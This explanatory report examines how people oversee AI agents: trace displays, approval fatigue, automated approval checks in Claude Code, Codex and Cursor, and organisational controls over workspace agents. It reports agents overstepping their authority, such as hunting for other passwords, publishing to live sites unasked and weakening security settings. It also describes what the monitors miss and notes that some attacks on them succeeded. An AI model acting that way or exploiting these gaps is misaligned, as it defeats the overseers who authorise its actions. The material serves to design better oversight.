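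If people miss errors because traces are long and dull, a better display might help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft system in which users plan with an agent and approve its riskier actions.

In the first study, people used the existing display to run the pizza order, tuna recipe and aquarium pass tasks at the same time. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong. The researchers probably drew on the same sessions as the earlier report on Magentic-UI.

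The errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none reached the correct answer. Another person believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the shopping cart, although it had added only two.

Some answers also depended on choices the user had not made. Aquarium prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed differed on whether to use the average, highest or weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which only two people noticed. An interface cannot show whether such an answer is right until the user has decided what she wants.

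For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A citation display explained the answer in text linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a museum member would bring no guests. People then judged whether finished answers were correct, and they could also look at the full trace.

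| Display | Wrong answers that people judged properly | Average time spent on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 542 seconds |

Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. People also spent the longest on the specification, which may have helped. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. The developers had a similar habit of judging the work by the plan. But an agent can visit the right websites in a sensible order and still copy the wrong price from one of them.

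The third study therefore put a specification inside the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and the user could click through to the evidence. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
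| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display improved accuracy by two judgements out of 48. Calculations from the published averages show that people identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one. So the new display helped people find errors about 40 seconds sooner, but not find more of them.

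People were also more confident when they missed an error. The researchers suspect that this was because of the green ticks, which were easy to see and sometimes wrong. The display showed a tick whenever the trace recorded a requirement as met, even if it wasn't. Users could work down the list and feel they had checked the answer when they had only read the agent's claims in a neater form.

With so few people, these estimates are all rough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues express the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so accuracy could have improved or worsened. The interval for the time to find an error runs from −1.54 to 0.12. It just includes zero, so there may have been no gain in speed. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes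 zero.

People might also do worse outside a laboratory. In the third study, participants could search the web freely, and many redid the task themselves to check the answer. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

### Looking up a fact and finding an error

Zhao and colleagues had a more encouraging result with AgentGUI. People answered questions about traces 38% faster with it than with an existing viewer, and got 93% of them right, compared with 80%. A single score of 50% with the existing viewer explains part of the gap in accuracy. People also reported less effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

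Each of the eight participants studied two traces, one per display, of agents training an image classifier or improving a prompt for medical questions. Each trace came with 14 or 15 questions about things like how the agent had divided its time, which files it had produced and which commands it had run. The quiz also included guidance on where to find the relevant information.

This is a different task from finding errors. Suppose the shop owner has the trace of the agent that prepared her expense report. If she has an AgentGUI-style question, such as how many receipts the agent opened, she knows what to look for and can stop when she finds the answer in the trace. To find out whether the agent got anything wrong, she has to decide which amounts to compare with the photographs, and she can't rule out an error until she has checked all 60 receipts.

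A reader can also get a correct answer to the first kind of question from the trace and a misleading answer to the second. If the agent misread $18.50 as $13.50, the trace accurately shows that it recorded $13.50, and the reader has to check the receipt to find the mistake. An omission may leave no evidence. The agents comparing suppliers never considered late deliveries, for example, but no step in their traces looks wrong.

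The results from AgentGUI and Magentic-UI are therefore compatible. A clear display makes each check quicker, and people could find more errors if they used the time saved to make more checks. The AgentGUI study did not test whether people do this. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, participants seem to have answered sooner instead.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined people who watched an agent as it worked on web pages, whereas in the trace studies the agent had already finished. The pages contained dark patterns, which are designs meant to manipulate visitors, such as a consent box for data sharing that is already ticked.

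The researchers built 16 websites modelled on popular shopping, social media and video sites, and put one manipulative design in each. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised eight others by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent. They could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

Supervision seemed to help. Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when supervising. The paper's text describes an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table of results shows ten improvements, four ties at 100% and two declines. These are the five designs that supervisors avoided least often:

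| Design | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded choice | 46% | 82% |
| Settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Pressure to disclose personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

In an earlier test without supervisors, Operator had stopped to ask the user what to do on these same five sites and avoided the manipulation on the other eleven without help. This suggests that supervision was weakest where the agent left the decision to the person. An agent's question protects users only if they recognise what is wrong with saying yes, and many participants thought of registration, for instance, as normal, so they had no reason to object to it.

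It is hard to tell how much of the overall gain came from the supervisors. Some of it probably came from Operator, which Tang and colleagues had chosen because it was the best of six agents at avoiding these designs. The supervisors were also quick to stop a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This often protected them from manipulation they had not noticed. But they were watching recordings and lost nothing by skipping one, while a real shopper who stops the agent still has to make the purchase.

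Watching an agent also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation 66% of the time when supervising an agent, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One accepted its choice of trash bags, then went back to the site and decided the bags might be too small. Thirteen of the 22 people had to guess why the agent made its choices.

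The same could happen to the shop owner when an agent compares suppliers in a browser. She would probably notice if the agent misread a price on the page in front of her, but she would be less likely to notice if it never opened a supplier's page.

### Several agents at once

Most of these studies gave people one agent or one trace at a time. Only two observed people managing several agents at once, and neither measured how this affected the errors people caught.

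In the first of the Magentic-UI studies, all 12 people ran three tasks at the same time. Sixteen of the 31 completed attempts ended in a wrong result, but nobody did the same tasks one by one, so the study cannot show whether divided attention caused the errors. Some people found it hard to return to a session after working on another. One said that if they missed a point when it came up, it was hard to go back.

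Long and colleagues compared two sets of tools in an experiment with 16 developers. With the new tools, a planning tool and a dashboard, developers supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest moment and reported that keeping track took less effort. Fourteen of the 16 preferred the new tools, but the developers did not feel significantly more in control with them. The experiment did not include code review.

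Both studies lasted under an hour and a half, used small tasks, and included only people who had experience with AI agents. They therefore provide little evidence about an office worker who runs four agents every day for months. Long and colleagues also cite a six-week trial in which three research agents ran at once and users could not manage the amount of information.

The fan-out formula gives a rough idea of the problem until someone runs a direct test. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. If each agent works for 20 minutes between visits, a person who spends 10.8 minutes on each visit can keep up with 2.9 agents, and one who spends 5.8 minutes can keep up with 4.4. Someone running four agents would have to work nearly as fast as people did when they missed the defect.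 The comparison is loose, because those times cover whole tasks, including the wait for the agent and any repairs. But running more agents leaves less time for each, and a person who skips checks to keep up may feel just as confident as before.

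## From approving each action to automated checks

Permission prompts take time that people could spend reviewing results. They appear throughout a job, and most are for harmless commands. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor have each introduced a second model that answers most of these prompts for the user.

### Approval fatigue

A person who runs more agents has to answer more approval prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI, where 720 of 10,000 actions by Codex agents would have needed a person's approval. Suppose each agent takes 200 actions an hour (an invented figure). One agent would then send about 14 prompts an hour, and five would send 72, more than one a minute. At 20 seconds each, the user of five agents would spend 24 minutes of every hour reading prompts, and successive prompts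 would often come from different jobs.

Many people read permission prompts less carefully as they answer more of them. This decline in attention, called approval fatigue, resembles Bainbridge's point that people cannot keep watching effectively when very little happens.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex but think more about plans. That may be right, but the figures don't prove it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of commands. A high approval rate can also occur without fatigue, since OpenAI's automated check approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Users may also reject a mostly good plan because they want changes to it.

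Many people avoid approval prompts, so for them the realistic alternative to an automated check is no check. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned prompts off or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which can do almost anything.

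### Four ways to control an agent's actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* compares four arrangements, which differ in how much protection they give and how much work they leave to the user:

| Arrangement | What can stop a harmful action | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user refuses it | Answer every prompt |
| Sandbox | The action cannot reach its target | Adjust the limits when a job needs a new tool or website |
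| No prompts | Almost nothing apart from the model's own caution | Nothing |
| Automated approval check | A second model blocks it | Answer an occasional prompt |

Suppose the shop's owner asked the website agent only to repair the contact form, but it tries to publish its new layout. Under manual approval, the agent waits for the owner, who has to recognise from the command that it would change the live site. In a sandbox without internet access, the command fails, but so would publishing a change she did want, until she changed the limits. If the agent runs without approval prompts, the layout goes live at once. An automated check compares the command with her request and would probably block it because she didn't ask for a new layout.

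Users can also combine these arrangements. A sandbox limits the damage when the check wrongly approves something, and the check can catch a harmful action that the sandbox would allow. When Anthropic launched its check in March 2026, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended running agents in isolated environments. By September, the company's documentation described isolation as optional extra protection.

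### What auto mode checks and what it lets through

Anthropic's check, auto mode, began as a research preview for Claude Code users on the Team plan and came to the $20 Pro plan in May. On 14 August it became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or organisation had set a different one. According to the December version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is also the starting mode on other plans for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, for anyone with a recent version of the tool.

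Say a programmer asks an agent to add the delivery charge to the shop's website and open a pull request. Under the rules in the September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the job might go like this:

1. The agent reads basket.js and searches the project for other files that use the price. Reading changes nothing, so these actions pass freely.
2. It edits basket.js. Edits inside the project folder also pass freely, because the programmer can review them with git. A few protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are an exception, and edits to those go to the check.
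3. It runs the tests. Shell commands normally go to the check, which approves this one.
4. A test fails because the password for the payment service has expired. The agent starts searching the computer for another password. The check blocks the search, since the programmer never offered her other passwords for this job.
5. Claude Code passes the refusal to the agent, which writes a simple stand-in for the payment service and tests against that.
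6. The agent uploads its branch and opens the pull request. The check approves both actions, because they match the request.
7. The agent tries to publish the new version to the live site. The check blocks this, because the programmer asked for a pull request and nothing more.

In March the check worked in two stages. A quick first pass gave a yes or no answer and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the model reasoned about it at greater length before deciding. The check receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left the explanations out so that an agent could not argue for its own action.

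The check also covers subagents. To a subagent, the lead agent's instructions look like a user's request, so anything they contain would seem to have the user's permission. Claude Code therefore checks the instructions before the subagent starts, each action while it works, and the full record of its actions at the end.

### When Claude Code still asks the user

If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts. Approving the next prompt turns auto mode on again. Users can also write rules that always require a prompt for certain actions, such as uploads to the shared repository. The first time an agent opens a file outside the project folder, Claude Code prompts the user to decide whether to keep allowing such access.

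A user can also set limits in ordinary language. If she writes "don't publish until I've reviewed it", the check treats this as a reason to block publishing, even if the agent decides the condition has been met. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks the action in every mode.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working rather than stop to ask for clarification, unless the user's instructions or a skill call for questions. This is useful when somebody leaves an agent running overnight. It would have been less useful to the shop owner, whose report agent found two price lists and was right to ask about them.

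An approval check screens for harm and permission, and does little to assess the quality of the work. The website agent could keep redesigning the contact form without being blocked, because every edit would be inside the project folder. The check also wouldn't catch the agent that misread $18.50 as $13.50. Auto mode replaces the user's answers to approval prompts, but she still has to review the result.

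### The results at launch

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, meaning that it tried something dangerous that went beyond what the user had authorised. The first pass alone made far more false alarms but missed fewer dangerous actions:

| Stage | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
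|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

For every 10,000 ordinary actions, this means about 40 wrong blocks instead of 850. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, which makes sense if users would otherwise be likely to turn off every check.

The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. By a standard statistical calculation, the true rate for cases like these could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The check may do better or worse on those.

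Because dangerous actions are rare, most blocks can be false alarms even if the check rarely blocks a harmless action. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the launch rates, the check would stop about 8 of them and block about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. Each mistake does little harm, since the agent usually finds another way to do the same thing. But Claude Code lists recently blocked actions and lets the user retry them with her approval. If she finds that most were harmless, she could easily start approving these by reflex too.

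Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action. It said auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic paid for an experiment on how many people approve actions carefully. A research company recruited 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

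They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures allow a fuller breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If each command had gone to both the tester and auto mode's check, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands the check allowed, which is below their overall rate, so they did not make up for its misses. Adding a person as attentive as these testers would cause many interruptions for very little benefit.

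The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. At the hypothetical rate of 200 actions an hour, a person would reach 50 prompts in about three and a half hours with one agent, or 42 minutes with five.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

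The testers were paid to work through made-up tasks and had no stake in the project, so they had less reason to read a command than a programmer whose own database is at risk. But they were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, both of which should have helped the testers catch them.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than following the same person as they tire. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group with more than 50 prompts may have included more careless testers from the start. Fatigue is still a likely cause, but the experiment may exaggerate its effect. With only one planted command, testers also had no chance to learn from a mistake. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people seemed more alert just after a visible failure,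 and a programmer who has lost files to a bad command may read the next one carefully.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was testing its own product. An outside company recorded the testers' answers, but Anthropic decided what to publish. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so its account compares people and auto mode only on how often they allowed harmful ones. The check may also have been better suited to the kinds of command in the test than to those that come up in ordinary work.

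These are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers, but they probably don't reverse the result. Real users would have to be more than six times as attentive as the testers to match the check. An experiment from outside Anthropic, cited by Long and colleagues, also provides some support, since most developers in it missed an agent's malicious code. The experiment is much weaker evidence about people who actually read each command, because it measured how people usually behave, not how well a careful reviewer could do.

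Deliberate attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's checks have mostly failed, but some have succeeded.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how serious the harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how clearly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

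Harm at severity level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures are shares of *flagged* sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and serious harm occurred in 10 of each. If the safety system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. These numbers are invented, but something like this could happen because auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the safety system more chances to flag something minor.

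People also choose their mode according to the job. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he goes back to approving each action by hand when he works on live systems, because a mistake could be catastrophic. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious damage. The bias could also go the other way, since people who choose manual approval may be more careful in general. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to assign similar jobs to the two modes at random and count the harm in every session, flagged or not.

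### What people do with fewer interruptions

According to Vorwerck, Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions in auto mode and checks them when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. He switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, so he can read each comment before Claude posts it.

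According to the fan-out formula, one person can keep up with five agents if each runs for 2 minutes between prompts and each prompt takes 30 seconds. If each agent runs for 18 minutes between prompts, the number rises to 37. Nobody could properly review the work of 37 agents, so the limit is now the time it takes to check results.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. The people who adopted auto mode may already have been heavier users, so the mode itself may account for only part of the difference. Somebody still has to review the extra pull requests. People used to spend a few seconds approving each of many small actions, but now they need longer stretches of attention to review finished work, and the studies of code review suggest that they miss many problems there too.

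### The checks in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works in a sandbox, where routine actions need no approval. If an action would go beyond the sandbox's limits, such as reaching a blocked website, a separate agent decides whether to allow it.

In OpenAI's illustration, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. Most of the reduction in reviewing comes from the sandbox, and OpenAI advises users to set its limits carefully before they rely on the reviewer. Auto-review does not examine actions inside the sandbox, so deleting the wrong file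 in the agent's own project folder would not trigger a review.

Trębacz and colleagues used invented cases to estimate how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses, because real ones were too rare in OpenAI's own use. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overreached, for example by weakening security settings. They warn that it does not guarantee security.

Cursor's version is also called Auto-review, and it is the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a small model that reviews actions not already covered by the sandbox or a list of approved commands. The model can open files before it decides, which matters for a command like `python script.py` because its safety depends on what the script contains.

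Cursor's engineers tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of their own work, plus invented cases with more serious risks. They ran the same cases repeatedly. If the model allowed an action six times and blocked it four, they usually took this as a sign that their written policy was unclear, and tightened it.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
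| Actions that reach the check | Most shell commands, network requests and uses of outside tools | Those that need to go beyond the sandbox | Those that neither the sandbox nor an approved list covers |
| Actions it blocks | 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's test | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Overreaching actions it misses | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of invented cases | No figure given |
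| Repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | No limit given |

These percentages do not show which check is best, because each company tested its own product on its own cases and the checks receive different actions. A check that receives only unusual actions will block a larger share of them. Codex's 1%, for example, becomes 0.07% if we count all 10,000 actions instead of the 720 that reached the reviewer.

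Gomes and McPeak also report that about 7% of conversations in this mode include at least one interruption, a figure closer to what users notice. Someone who starts 30 conversations a day would be interrupted in about two of them.

### Automated checks for general users

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The change brought the same arrangement to people who do not program.

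According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, people using Claude in a web browser can approve actions manually, let Claude check them automatically, or skip all approvals. Automatic approval uses more of their subscription's allowance because the checks require extra processing by the model. In every mode, Claude needs the user's explicit permission before it changes permission settings, authorises another service or enters sensitive information into a website. Anthropic prohibits some other actions, including purchases and permanent deletions.

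The case for an automated check is in one way stronger for the shop owner than for a programmer, because she cannot read most commands. Her approval gives little protection even when she is paying attention. A model that can read the commands might detect a mix-up between files she hasn't used and files she hasn't changed.

However, Anthropic says the results it published in August apply specifically to Claude Code. It lets edits in the project folder pass freely partly because programmers can review them with git, a reason that does not apply to an ordinary folder of accounts. An automated check may also have less information about what is normal in a small shop than in a software project. Sending a price list to an outside address could be a leak or the way the shop places its weekly order.

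The return to manual prompts also helps her less than it helps a programmer. If the automated check keeps blocking Claude in Chrome, Claude starts asking for permission at each step. She then has to judge the actions herself, and she may have less information than the check had about why earlier ones were blocked.

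## Who deploys agents in an organisation and who answers for them

The shop owner chooses her agents' settings and deals with the results herself. In a larger organisation, one employee can build an agent, dozens of colleagues can run it, and an administrator who has never used it can decide what it is allowed to do.

OpenAI released workspace agents for such organisations on 22 April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), they use the technology behind Codex, run in the cloud and succeed GPTs, the company's customised chatbots. OpenAI's accounting team built one that prepares parts of the month-end accounts, and anyone on the team can run it. At the software company Rippling, a sales consultant without an engineering team built an agent that writes briefings on possible deals, work that Rippling says used to take sales staff five or six hours a week.

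People who couldn't write good instructions themselves benefit from a colleague's, but they also inherit the colleague's mistakes. If 30 people run an agent every week, one wrong instruction can produce 30 wrong results a week, 29 of them for people who didn't write it. Copying an agent also makes mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes how one team at the software company Zapier used Cowork to analyse engineering delays and other teams then adopted its method. If the first team later finds a mistake, somebody has to remember which teams copied the method.

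### Building an agent that colleagues can run

Suppose Harlow, the shop's supplier, pays 40 businesses of its own every week. An analyst in its finance team wants an agent to prepare the payment file, a list of bank accounts and amounts that Harlow emails to its bank. Following OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, she might build it like this:

1. She describes the job: collect the week's approved invoices, look up each supplier's bank details, make the file and send it. ChatGPT drafts a plan, which she corrects before it builds the agent.
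2. She uploads a list of bank details and connects the company's shared drive and email. For each app, she chooses whether the agent uses the account of the person running it or a shared account. She picks a shared email account so that colleagues don't each need access to the payments mailbox.
3. By default, the agent asks before it sends or changes anything in an app. She switches this off for email because the prompts slow her down. To limit the risk, she writes that the agent may email only the bank. ChatGPT turns this into a rule, which she reviews and saves.
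4. She tests the agent in a preview with last week's invoices and compares its file with the one she made by hand. They match.
5. She shares the agent with the finance group. Members can run it and read its instructions, but she does not let them edit it.
6. She schedules a run every Thursday that lists the invoices due. On Friday, someone runs the agent by hand to send the file.

The shared account in step 2 lets everyone who can run the agent email the bank, including people who could not do so from their own accounts. OpenAI recommends using a service account, which belongs to no individual, and giving it as little access as possible. If the analyst connected her personal account instead, her colleagues could send messages in her name. Agents in Slack, the workplace messaging program, have to use shared connections because Slack cannot pause a run while each person logs in.

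The rule in step 3 limits what the agent can ask an app to do, but not what information the app returns. It ensures that the file goes to the bank, though the account numbers in it could still be wrong.

Sharing an agent with a group saves work because new members get access automatically and people who leave the group lose it. But someone who was also invited individually keeps access after leaving the group, so an employee who moves from finance to sales could still run the payments agent months later.

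### The administrator's controls

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), written a week after the launch, sets out what administrators can control:

| Area | What the administrator can do |
|---|---|
| People | Decide who can run agents, build them, publish them, and publish ones that use shared accounts |
| Tools | Choose which apps are available and whether agents can only read from them or also make changes |
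| Actions | Restrict the details of an action across the whole organisation, for example which addresses agents can email |
| Spending | Set limits for the organisation or for people in a particular role |
| Records | Retrieve each agent's configuration, its changes and the traces of its runs |
| Suspension | Unpublish or delete an agent |

In April, administrators could not set a spending limit for a single agent. An agent that replied to every message in a busy Slack channel could use up much of a team's allowance, leaving too little for the payments agent at the end of the month.

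The controls also depend on which plan the organisation pays for. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, Enterprise and Edu customers can give different roles access to different apps, while administrators on the cheaper Business plan turn an app on or off for everyone. If Harlow is on the Business plan and turns on an email app for its sales team, the finance team gets it too.

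Default settings matter because busy administrators may never change them. OpenAI left workspace agents off at launch for Enterprise customers. But Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* states that Cowork is on unless an owner disables it, except in organisations set up for American health-privacy rules. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*, reported that Microsoft's identity service would soon let administrators decide whether employees can create blueprints, which are templates for agents' identities. This permission would be on by default.

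In September, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presented an always-on agent that can work on its own. By 2 December, dots were on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. An administrator may therefore be deploying agents without having changed any settings. Dots can look for ways to help before the user asks.

Administrators can now also use an agent to change permissions and spending limits in a conversation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex*. This is quicker than searching through settings, but an instruction such as "let finance use email" doesn't specify whether finance can send messages or only read them, so the administrator still has to check the result.

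For agents that can change outside systems, OpenAI tells administrators to decide how people will review, approve and reverse the agents' actions before many employees start using the agents. The software has places to record some of these decisions, but Harlow has to make them.

### A wrong payment file

In June, a freight company that works for Harlow changes banks. The analyst tells the agent the new account number in a conversation, and her own runs use it from then on, but she forgets to correct the list she uploaded. In July she goes on holiday, and a colleague runs the agent for the first time. The agent takes the number from the old list and emails the bank a file that pays €18,000 into the wrong account.

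The case is invented, but in April ChatGPT did keep an agent's memory separate for each user, so the analyst's correction would not have reached her colleague. OpenAI's launch announcement promised that agents would improve as teams used them. With separate memories, some improvements reach only the person who made the correction, and she may not realise that her colleagues are getting different results.

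Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, cite four conditions that other researchers consider necessary for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions (she is not exhausted, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. Even if all three people at Harlow were alert and conscientious, each lacked some of the necessary power or knowledge:

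| Person | What they could have known | What they could have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The new account number, and that her uploaded list was out of date | The mistake, by correcting the list before her holiday |
| Colleague | The number in the old list, but not that it was wrong | The run, by not starting it, but not the email once the run had begun, unless he happened to notice in time |
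| Administrator | That the agent could email the bank without asking | Every such email, by blocking the action or the use of shared accounts |

The analyst had the best chance of preventing the mistake, but she was away when it happened. Her analytics page would have shown only how many people had used the agent and how often.

A permission prompt would have let the colleague stop the email, but he would have seen a file with 40 account numbers and had no reason to doubt any of them. He would probably have approved it, and the approval would have been in his name. An automated approval check might also have approved the email, since he had asked for the payment file to be sent to the bank.

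The administrator could have blocked the email but could not have known the freight company's bank details. Blocking all payments by agents would have prevented this loss, but it would also have stopped every correct payment the agent made.

A better safeguard would be to have the agent read bank details from the accounting system, where Harlow keeps its current records, and have a short program check every number in the file against them before the email goes out. The analyst could also have asked her colleague to do a trial run before she left, since her own tests could not reveal a problem that affected only other people. Both measures need someone to keep the accounting records up to date.

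Harlow would presumably still owe the freight company its money, whoever was at fault. Within the company, it would be easy to blame the colleague because he started the run, although he had the least chance of seeing the problem.

### What the records would show

The freight company might not complain until its invoice is overdue, perhaps five weeks later. What Harlow can find out by then depends on which product it uses:

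| Product | What administrators can see | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Configurations, changes and traces of runs | Logs more than 30 days old, unless the company downloaded them |
| Claude Cowork | Recorded sessions, and a live stream of events | Prompts and the details of actions, which the live stream leaves out by default |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | A list of agents from many suppliers, with their owners and tools | What an agent did, if its platform does not share this |

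OpenAI's records show when an agent used its memory, so they could help explain why the analyst and her colleague got different results. But according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, the records are available only to Enterprise and Edu customers and are kept for 30 days. After five weeks, the log of the July run would be gone unless Harlow had set up a system to download it. Harlow could still check the payment file and the agent's uploaded list, which might be enough to find the mistake.

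Cowork keeps two records of sessions that run on employees' computers. Administrators on the Enterprise plan can retrieve one, for which Anthropic also describes a 30-day window. The other is a copy on the computer itself, which administrators cannot delete centrally, so a conversation about bank details may remain on a laptop after the company's official record has gone.

The other record is a stream of events that Cowork sends to the company's own monitoring software once an administrator sets this up. The company can decide how long to keep it. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that the stream shows which tools Claude used, whether each action succeeded, and whether a person approved it or Claude went ahead under existing permissions. In current versions, the stream leaves out the text of prompts and the details of actions unless an administrator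 turns them on. Administrators cannot do this for sessions that start on the web or a phone, or for scheduled tasks in the cloud. Without those details, Harlow might learn that the colleague approved an email at ten past four, but not which account numbers the file contained.

Leaving these details out is reasonable because a full record of prompts and files would put bank details, and perhaps employees' private questions, into another system that the company has to protect. But a company that chooses the shorter record should know in advance that it may not be able to reconstruct what happened if something goes wrong.

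Agent 365 is mainly an inventory of an organisation's agents. If Harlow's sales team built agents in Salesforce and its analysts built them in Databricks, the inventory would list both alongside Microsoft's own. On platforms that support it, administrators can also see what someone asked an agent to do, what the agent did and whether it succeeded. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents since the launch in May, though that figure does not show how many are still running.

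The payments agent would probably count as successful, since it made a file and sent it to the right bank. The inventory would name the analyst as the agent's owner, which would help Harlow decide whom to call. But the listing would not show whether the analyst was at work or had looked at the agent recently. Harlow would also have to name a deputy and tell him what the job involves.

### What EU law requires

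Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The company that makes such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Depending on the circumstances, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
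- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
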